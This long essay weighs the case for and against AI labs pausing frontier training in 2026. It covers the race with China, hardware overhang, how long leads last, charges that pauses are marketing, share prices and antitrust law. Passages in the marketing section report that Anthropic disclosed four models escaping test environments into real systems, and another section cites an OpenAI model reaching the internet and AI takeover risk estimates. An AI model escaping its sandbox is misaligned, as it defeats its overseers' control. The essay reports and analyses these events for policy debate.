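The most common argument against pausing first is that the most capable model will come from whoever is still training, so a lab that stops gives up its position and the danger it feared arrives anyway. Hassabis put this argument briefly when he said that a pause by one company would be "no use".

### What a careful lab gives up

Suppose one lab, Alder, is four months ahead of another, Birch. Alder finds that its next model would be dangerous and stops for good. If Birch continues at the same pace, it will build an equally dangerous model four months after Alder would have. Even a permanent pause by Alder therefore delays the danger by at most four months.

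Meanwhile, customers who want the best model move to Birch, and Alder loses the revenue that paid for its computers and safety staff. Alder's safety research suffers too. If researchers learn more from newer models, as Amodei argues, a lab that stays with today's models will miss what it could have learned from next year's. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, and Alder would have weaker defences to offer when Birch released its model. Lawmakers and other companies would have less reason to copy Alder's safety practices.

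These losses matter to the rest of the world mainly if Alder is the more careful lab. In Carlsmith's example, extinction was ten percentage points more likely if the competitor won the race, so a pause that let the competitor win would be worth it only if the extra time reduced the risk by more than ten points. If both sides were equally careful, the change of winner would add no risk for the pause to offset. Each lab is likely to think it is more careful than its competitors, which can't be true of all of them.

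### Who makes the argument

People in Washington who raise this objection usually have China in mind. According to Huamani and Chan, the Trump administration has long regulated AI lightly in the hope that American AI will surpass China's. Axios reported that labs and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China and its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People outside Trump's circle share the worry. In Senate testimony, the former White House official Chhabra (2025) urged the United States to keep as large a lead as possible in AI and many other technologies.

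Anthropic has made the same case for some time. In The Wall Street Journal, Amodei (2025) called for strong export controls and said the incoming government could establish "a historic advantage" in AI. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and argued that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for AI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, compared Anthropic's certainty on this subject to religious dogma and accused the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

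In June, Anthropic applied the argument to pauses, warning that unilateral or poorly coordinated slowdowns could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept going, according to Dawn. In November, Amodei called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was the threat from authoritarian states. But he evidently thinks America's lead can survive a six-week delay to pretraining.

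Zuckerberg objects instead that every lab can slow its own work when safety requires it. In the September post quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he argued that labs have good reason to do so, because users don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause. Meta had held back Muse "for several months" without asking anyone to join it. He made the same case later that month, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise sees little need for a slowdown and expects the market to hold companies to account, ETV Bharat reported.

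So Zuckerberg is comfortable with unilateral pauses and sees no need for coordinated ones, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's position in June. The incentives he describes are real for faults that customers notice, but they are weaker for a model that misbehaves only inside the lab, and for an accident so large that the company could never pay for the damage. They also don't help a lab that wants to be careful but fears that a rival will take its customers first.

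Meta has become harder to leave out of any agreement. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued in October that Meta's arrival at the frontier had ended any hope of pacing, since coordination fails if one party refuses. That is too strong as a general rule, because a holdout does less damage the further behind it is, but Meta is no longer far behind.

Some people at the labs accept that the race is real but reject the conclusion. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", Huamani and Chan reported.

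### Would progress jump after a pause?

An older argument is that a pause could be dangerous even if everyone observed it. During the pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. When it ended, labs would use all of these in their next models, and people would face one sudden jump in capability instead of several smaller ones they could adapt to. The stored-up computing power is called a hardware overhang. Altman used the argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

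Suppose capability would normally rise by one step a month and every lab stops for six months. Even if the labs made up all six steps in the next month, their models would be no more capable than they would have been without the pause. The harm comes from the sudden jump, and labs could reduce it by agreeing to scale up gradually after the pause.

The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website replies that racing doesn't guarantee gradual change either. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might discover algorithms efficient enough for the same chips to run thousands of copies of it. Once training ends, a lab can also use the large amount of hardware it trained the model on to run it. And building smarter AIs sooner doesn't by itself teach anyone how to make them care about what their developers want. The website adds that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware,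 which would have made any overhang worse. This casts doubt on how seriously he took the argument, but doesn't refute it.

The replies don't solve the problem for long pauses. AI Futures Project, which supports slowing down, calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. The group is less concerned about this for a slowdown within the United States, which it expects to gain about a year at most. The problem hardly matters for a pause of weeks at one lab. When OpenAI restricted training on Astra-class models in August, it shifted most of the chips to other models within a week.

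According to the overhang argument, a paused lab could make a dangerous jump when it restarts by using the chips and ideas it stored up. The same jump could let the lab recover much of its position soon after restarting, so anyone who accepts the argument should expect a pause to set the lab back less in the long run.

### How long the leads are

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a gap in points can be converted into a rough gap in months. The table does this for leading models released by the end of April 2026.

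| Developer | Model | Score | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China, open-weight) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The order of the American labs is uncertain because Epoch's margins of error for them overlap. The scores also reflect what companies have released, and a lab's best model may not be public. Anthropic was withholding Mythos from general release that spring, so it was probably further ahead than the table suggests. A lab deciding whether it can pause without falling behind can't see its rivals' unreleased models either.

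Even with good scores, a lag in months depends on how one counts. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that comparing a model with the nearest one above or below it will understate or overstate the lag, respectively. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the Chinese and US models and measure the distance between the lines.

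This helps explain why published figures differ. Epoch AI says that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, though, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model was well ahead of both.

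Epoch found that Chinese models as a whole lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a small percentage gap can represent a lag of months. Kimi K2.6's score on Epoch's index was only about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro's.

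The lag may be longer for abilities that would prompt a pause. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If that holds, a lab that withholds a model with dangerous hacking abilities has roughly half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

In November, Amodei estimated that the leading American labs were a few months apart and at most six to 12 months ahead of China, which is broadly in line with these measurements. According to the small outlet HODL FM, Anthropic said in its May paper that America might secure a longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, if it acted on export controls and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

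### What a delay does to a lead

The next table shows how much of a lead remains after a pause. Two months is roughly the gap between the leading American labs, four months is Epoch's recent average for open-weight models, and nine months is the middle of Amodei's range for China. The table assumes that Alder makes no progress during the pause while its rival continues at full speed.

| Alder's lead | After two weeks | After six weeks | After six months |
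|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.5 months | 0.6 months | Rival leads by 4 months |
| Four months | 3.5 months | 2.6 months | Rival leads by 2 months |
| Nine months | 8.5 months | 7.6 months | 3 months |

A six-week pause would use up more than two-thirds of a two-month lead over an American competitor, but only about 15% of a nine-month lead over China. So a lab that pauses for a few weeks has much more to fear from its American competitors than from China. The China argument becomes strong for pauses of around six months or more, and no lab has announced a training pause that long.

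These are worst cases, because a lab that stops only pretraining, as Anthropic did in November, continues its other research. But short delays can add up. If each 14-day waiting period set Anthropic back by the full two weeks, the waits for four new frontier models in a year would use up nearly all of a two-month lead.

The table may also overstate how much a rival gains when the leader pauses, because followers learn from leaders and may slow down when there is less to learn. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has a raw lead of four to eight months over China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The group attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

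A follower that takes 12 months to cover a six-month gap is moving at half its usual speed. At that speed, a six-month halt would shorten the leader's lead by three months. A nine-month lead would shrink to six months and a four-month lead to one, while a leader only two months ahead would end up one month behind.

This reply is much more useful to a government than to a lab acting alone. If only Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could still distil OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic's American rivals do a lot of original research, so they would probably slow down very little. A single lab can still deny followers a model to learn from by not releasing it. The hold on Mythos cost Anthropic sales, but it gave other developers fewer chances to distil the model.

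The lead also depends on computing power and on how AI is applied. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. A short pause would leave that lead in place. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow" and says China is most likely to dominate in applying AI, for example in manufacturing. Delaying an American pretraining run would have little effect on competition in applications.

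### Losing a lead to theft

A lab can also lose its lead without pausing. If spies copy a model's weights, the developer loses its lead in that model as soon as the thieves can run it, so a nine-month lead could disappear within days. The thieves would still need enough chips to use the model widely, and they wouldn't necessarily know how to build its successor.

AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined government. Racing to build superhuman AI could therefore give China the same abilities almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security as fast as possible might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

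Whether a pause spent on security helps a lab keep its lead depends on how far ahead the lab is. Suppose Alder puts the chance that a foreign government will steal its next model at 30%, and thinks a six-week pause would cut this to 10%. Suppose also that a theft would wipe out Alder's lead over that country. If Alder is nine months ahead and carries on, its expected lead is 0.7 × 9, or 6.3 months. If it pauses, the lead shrinks to about 7.6 months but is less likely to be lost, so its expected lead is 0.9 × 7.6, or about 6.8 months, which is more than if it had carried on. If Alder is only four months ahead, its expected lead is about 2.4 months if it pauses and 2.8 if it carries on.

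With these invented numbers, the two options are equal at a lead of a little over six months, the low end of Amodei's range for China. Security work is therefore a plausible but not decisive answer to the China objection. It doesn't address competition from American rivals, because they gain from Alder's pause whether or not anyone steals its model.

### Spending the lead

Supporters of a slowdown also argue that a lead is most valuable because it lets the leader slow down without falling behind, and that the leader should do so at the most dangerous stage. If the leader instead runs at full speed until AI can outperform people at nearly everything, it gets there a few months before its rivals but has had no more time than they had to make its models safe.

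In an illustration by AI Futures Project, AI at full speed would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost all intellectual work. The group thinks a system of safety cases could cut its assumed 75% risk of an AI takeover to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These are rough estimates, and 40% is still horrifying. But if the estimates are even approximately right, using the lead this way would reduce the risk of a takeover far more than losing a few months of the lead to China would probably increase it.

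This reply depends more than any other on the size of the lead. If American developers could use a full year's lead, the dangerous period could last 30 months instead of 18. A lab two months ahead of its nearest rival could extend it only to 20. The argument is therefore much stronger for American labs acting together, since each could slow down without losing ground to the others. Even then, their lead over China might not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

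Time is more useful late in the process, so a lab shouldn't use up its whole lead early. But leaders can always find a reason to wait a little longer. AI Futures Project notes that a government might change its mind in the meantime, or that people might agree the danger point has arrived only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. The group is confident that an aggressive slowdown would be right once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median dates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down aggressively already, but all support a moderate trial now, partly because the practice would help people carry out a later slowdown more competently.

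The group adds that American companies could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. But if they could see only what Chinese labs had released, they might miss a hidden advance of two or three months and restart too late.

In a milder reply, quoted by Huamani and Chan, Amodei writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He was discussing a possible agreement between countries to limit recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. If everyone slows down in proportion, their order stays the same, so the size of the lead hardly matters.

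A lab that slows down alone can lose its lead over a close rival. If Alder works at 80% of Birch's speed for a year, it loses about 2.4 months, which is more than the gap between some of the leading American labs. Alder could keep up the slower pace for nearly four years before a country nine months behind caught up. These figures assume that the gap in speed stays constant. If Birch used its newer models to speed up its own research, Alder's lead would run out sooner.

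Finally, a lab that loses first place keeps some influence, as Amodei says of the Race to the Top, and the year's events support him. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion while it withheld Mythos from general release, and Meta reached the frontier in October after delaying a Muse model for several months. But both companies only held back releases, so neither case shows what would happen to a lab that stopped training.

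A lab can probably fall a few months behind the leader and still have influence with customers and lawmakers. If it fell six or seven months behind, its models would be only as capable as those anyone can download.

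## The charge that pauses are marketing or keep competitors out

Many critics doubt that a lab gives anything up when it pauses, and think the pauses of 2026 were good business. They make three accusations, often together: that a pause advertises how powerful the product is, that it maintains a reputation for safety which customers and investors pay for, and that it helps bring about rules only large companies can afford to meet. Each accusation needs its own evidence, since one could be true of a lab even if the others are not.

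### Advertising the danger

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Tech Trenches traces this way of promoting AI to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Amodei led the research team that built it. OpenAI released smaller versions first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

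Critics remember OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a false alarm that made the company famous. That is partly unfair, since OpenAI couldn't know in February 2019 what people would do with the model. But OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so it lost no sales by withholding it.

The charge is harder to make about Mythos, because the four-month hold cost Anthropic revenue and its partners could test the model themselves. But an exclusive launch is still good publicity. Tech Trenches adds that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement. This is a fair criticism of the restriction as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless.

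David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI czar, is the best-known person to make the advertising charge. In May 2025 he said Amodei had a pattern of seeking headlines with "the most sensationalist version" of a concern, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but complained that nothing supported the level of alarm.

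Tech Trenches relies more on timing. The blogger says every Anthropic warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, though he admits he can't prove that anyone planned it. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic launches products so often. It released new models around the start of September, on 22 September and on 9 November, so every day in those ten weeks was within three and a half weeks of a launch.

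The charge is also hard to disprove. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. If an embarrassing break-in counts as advertising, just as an impressive result would, no disclosure could be evidence against the charge.

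### A reputation that pays

A lab might also pause to gain a reputation for caution, whatever people think of its latest model. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic presented the same pretraining delay to investors as a risk before its listing and to everyone else as safety leadership afterwards. Siddiqui (2026) was equally suspicious of OpenAI in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

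Anthropic hardly disputes that a reputation for safety is valuable, since its Race to the Top strategy depends on one. It warned in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So Anthropic has a commercial reason to be careful, not just to look careful. The accusation matters most when outsiders can't tell which it is doing, as with a training run they never see.

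It is less clear that investors were paying for restraint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi found that the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. If sacrifice were its selling point, the company would presumably have emphasised it, although lawyers have their own reasons for making a prospectus sound ordinary. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

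### Rules that only incumbents can afford

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to protect themselves instead of the public. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he predicted that government testing would leave new models waiting in a queue, Freedom Bunker reported. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made a related charge against Amodei's November proposals, arguing that rules made for labs with many lawyers would let incumbents write them and shut out newcomers, according to an earlier Freedom Bunker article.

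Suppose complying with a law costs any frontier lab $200 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would spend about 0.3% of its annual revenue on compliance. A challenger with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 40%, and might never find investors. Exempting small companies helps only until one of them approaches the frontier.

Other rules would hurt the leaders more, such as one that made every lab wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. The lab in front would be delayed first, while challengers could keep catching up at full speed. A leader trying to protect its position would have little reason to ask for such a rule, unless it expected the law to come with licences and paperwork that kept challengers out.

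A pause can keep competitors out only by making it easier to ask for a law that excludes them. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the labs to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. He wants liability for harmful products, rather than an approval system, to keep the labs in check.

Anthropic's November measures would fail his test, because Amodei presented them as first steps towards following the legislation he proposed. Failing the test doesn't establish a bad motive. A lab that sincerely feared its rivals' models would also want a law, since its own pause doesn't bind its rivals.

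### What happened to Anthropic's shares

The critics' most striking evidence is that Anthropic's shares jumped when Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after the company listed on Nasdaq. It listed on 19 November after selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

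| Date | Share price | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest | The shares had fallen below the offer price |
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close | Up about 11%, with index funds due to buy |
| 30 November, early | $98.85 | Amodei's essay is out |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | MSCI adds the shares to its indexes |
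| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | Nasdaq announces that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq 100 |

The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the gain on 30 November was worth roughly $260 billion on paper. Only the part of that gain that would not have happened anyway can be credited to the essay.

The general market explains little, since the Nasdaq rose only 1.45%. But Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies praised its newest model, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10% and 8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). None of the three needed a pause to rise. AI shares were recovering after a month of Wall Street's sharpest swings in years, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026).

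The timing also suggests that the index funds caused the rise. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported the stock up more than 3% at 8:53 a.m. in New York and linked the rise to the funds. Axios's first report on the essay, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), is timestamped 14 minutes later, though some traders may have read the essay before then.

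The gain was about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Slightly more than half of the day's rise came later. That timing fits funds buying towards the close better than it fits a reaction to an essay published before the market opened. Anthropic had sold only about 5% of the company in the offering, so forced buying could move the price a lot.

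The delay wasn't entirely news either, because the October prospectus had mentioned it. On 30 November investors learned how long the delay would be and what else the company was holding back. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had also heard weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown. Anyone who believed them might have taken the delay as a sign of a remarkable model, which is how critics say a pause works as advertising.

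Economists usually judge an announcement's effect by comparing the stock's movement with its normal behaviour. Anthropic's stock had traded for only six days before this announcement, too few to establish what was normal. It had climbed 24% from its low on 25 November to its close two days later without any essay. It then rose 8.3% on 3 December, when Nasdaq announced the index change, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

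The delay could also have had a real cost that was too small to notice in the share price. At the third quarter's rate, six weeks of Anthropic's entire revenue is about $7.8 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value at the offer price. The delay costs much less than that because, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the current models stay on sale. Only the prospect of a lasting loss to competitors would show up in a stock that moves by 10% in a day. The price suggests that investors didn't expect a disaster, but it's hard to infer more from it.

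Even if the essay had caused the whole rise, Anthropic could still have lost technical ground. Shareholders care about future profits, and they might expect the security work to prevent an expensive theft, or a new law to slow Google as well. Either would be worth money to them even if the next Claude arrived late and Google closed the gap. Rivals judging Anthropic's sacrifice need to know how much of its technical lead it lost.

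### OpenAI's "real competitive cost"

OpenAI has postponed its own stock market listing, so it has no daily share price for people to argue about. It says its September pause hurt its competitive position but has not said by how much. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic released a new model during the 11-day pause.

There is also a reason to discount it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity, Siddiqui reported. Stopping a training run costs a lab less during such a shortage, because the lab can earn money by using the freed chips to serve customers it would otherwise turn away. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the September pause this way, and the Pro plan may need different hardware.

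The postponed listing fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI paused to impress stock-market investors. It isn't strong evidence of good intentions either, because a volatile market for AI shares is reason enough to wait.

### A profitable pause can still help

Even if the critics are right that Anthropic expected to profit, the 18,000 security problems it says it fixed in its systems would still be fixed. A burglar alarm company profits from fear of burglars, but people still need to look at the crime figures to learn how common burglary is. The danger from AI likewise depends on what the models do, and the attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what Amodei or Altman stood to gain by discussing it.

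Some commentators also defend the motives. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejected the suggestion that Amodei wrote an earlier essay to protect his market position, and saw a sense of obligation in it instead. Outsiders can't determine which motive he had, but most safety questions can be answered without knowing.

Rivals do need to, at least roughly. In the signalling example, a willing Alder would accept a loss of up to 1 to open with a pause, and a racing Alder up to 1.5. Suppose the willing lab loses 0.9 from a four-week pause and the racing lab loses 1.6. Only the willing lab would pause, so Birch could trust the signal. But if customers and investors reward any lab that pauses with a gain worth 1, the racing lab's net loss falls to 0.6 and it pauses too, so Birch can't tell from a pause which kind of lab Alder is.

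To deter the racing lab again, the pause would have to make it lose more than 2.5. If losses grow in proportion to time, the pause would have to last a little over six weeks instead of four. The willing lab would then lose about 1.4 before the reward, which it could easily accept.

People who mainly want safer models should welcome the praise a lab gets for pausing, because it makes pauses more common. But a rival deciding whether to pause too should look for evidence that the lab gave up much more than the praise was worth.

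### Marks of an expensive pause

Outsiders can see some of what a lab gives up by pausing. A long pause costs more than a short one, and stopping several activities costs more than stopping one, because the lab has fewer other uses for its idle chips. Moving researchers to safety work slows the lab's other projects, especially if the researchers don't return. Lost revenue would be the clearest sign if labs published it. All of these signs are stronger evidence when someone outside the lab can confirm them. The table applies them to two of the year's training pauses.

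| Mark | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Activities stopped | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Staff moved | Unstated | Dozens, with more than 100 to follow |
| Revenue lost | No figure | No figure; existing models stayed on sale |
| Outside confirmation | Outside groups had examined its systems but not verified the repairs | A prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month |

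OpenAI's pause was much broader than Anthropic's but much shorter. If it halted all progress on frontier models for 11 days, Anthropic's 42-day pause in pretraining would have set research back as much only if pretraining accounted for about 26% of a lab's progress. Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days implies a share nearer 6%, which would mean OpenAI's pause set research back more. Competition for customers depends on when the next model arrives, and by that measure Anthropic probably gave up more.

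The best evidence against the charge in Anthropic's case is its reassignment of staff. Nolan reported that the first group came mainly from the teams that build its models and will work on safety and security indefinitely, and that the second includes several senior leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company will assess major algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training. Both measures could slow Anthropic after pretraining resumes. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley argued that people who looked only at the six weeks were missing these other sources of delay. However, the figures come from Anthropic itself, and some of the work protects its trade secrets, which a lab racing its competitors would also want to do.

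Neither lab does well on the test of lost revenue. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish quarterly results, so outsiders can look for lost sales. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considered disappointing and blamed largely on how its models compared with rivals' in practice. With changes of that size, it would be hard to detect the effect of delaying a model by a few weeks when customers have never seen it.

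## Whether labs may lawfully agree, and the case for leaving it to governments

Even labs that trusted each other completely might break the law by pausing together. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back, and it has no general exception for rivals who think their product is dangerous. That is one reason Amodei wants the government's help. Others think governments should make the decision instead of the labs.

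### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that a judge won't hear arguments in their favour. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A pacing agreement could count as a limit on output, and the choice of test would decide the outcome, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering one.

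Safety is a weak defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and a trade association couldn't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 the Court condemned a boycott by Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants and wanted higher fees, although it was willing to assume that the higher fees had improved their work.

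A lab that defends an agreement with its rivals to race less by saying that racing makes AI unsafe is making nearly the same argument as the engineers. Its case would be stronger if it pointed to a particular model that failed a particular test, and to the danger for people who never bought the model. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as "ancillary restraints", according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. A restraint is ancillary if it is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose Alder and Birch build a shared test for hacking ability and agree not to release a model until it has been tested. The delay then serves a joint project, which it would not do if they agreed only to train more slowly.

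Clubic reported that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have made things harder for themselves by how they talk. In his view, they could have announced joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow from it. Holland & Knight likewise contrasts a promise to slow down together with joint investment in safety research, where each lab still sets its own timetable. This is sensible advice for avoiding a lawsuit, but it doesn't give the labs what they say they need, because each would still be free to race.

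### Agreement, imitation and invitation

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. If Alder pauses and Birch reads about it and decides to copy Alder, neither has broken the law. But companies rarely write down an illegal agreement, so courts let plaintiffs use other evidence to show that one exists.

A recent case about hotels shows what can count as an agreement. In July 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The plaintiffs said that the hotels knowingly gave the software current, private data, largely followed its recommendations and acted against their own economic interests. The court found these allegations enough for the case to continue. A year earlier the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings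 bind federal courts in California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, though the allegations differed.

A pause is a convincing signal to rivals because it goes against the lab's commercial interests, but a court may treat such conduct as a sign of conspiracy. Labs can protect themselves by recording their own reasons for pausing. OpenAI, for example, could explain its September pause without mentioning a rival, because one of its models had reached the internet. Outside evaluators also need to be careful, because if the same group examined Alder and Birch and told each about the other's unreleased models, the arrangement would start to resemble the hotels' software.

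The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can act under its own statute against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2004 Valassis, one of two big American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, said on a public call with stock analysts that it would compete less aggressively on price if its rival did too, and would otherwise return to the price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006.

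A lab that publicly called on rivals to match its pause, and threatened to resume training if they didn't, would be saying something quite similar to what Valassis said. It could reply that, unlike Valassis, it was speaking to voters and lawmakers about a danger. Anthropic's June pledge is fairly safe legally because it names no rival and depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. Details such as names and a deadline would make a pledge more persuasive to rivals, but they would also make it look more like an offer.

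| What a lab does | Is there an agreement? | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses alone | No | Very low |
| Pauses at the same time as others | Not if each lab decides independently | Low, but higher if the labs talked or shared private plans first |
| Promises to pause if named rivals do | Not until a rival accepts | Moderate, since the promise may be an invitation and a matching promise may look like acceptance |
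| Signs a joint pause agreement | Yes | High, unless the government has given some protection |

### The waiver dispute

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between the labs or at least make them possible. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety measures. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could work together on safety without a waiver, Business Today reported. They had already been doing so for several weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Lehane compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines.

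Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were talking about different things. Airlines can share what they learn from near misses without agreeing to fly less, so the airline precedent doesn't cover the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei also wanted.

Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Two officials from the Biden administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption, in Kanter's case because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety and security work. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Perfil reported that he said on 17 September that none had asked.

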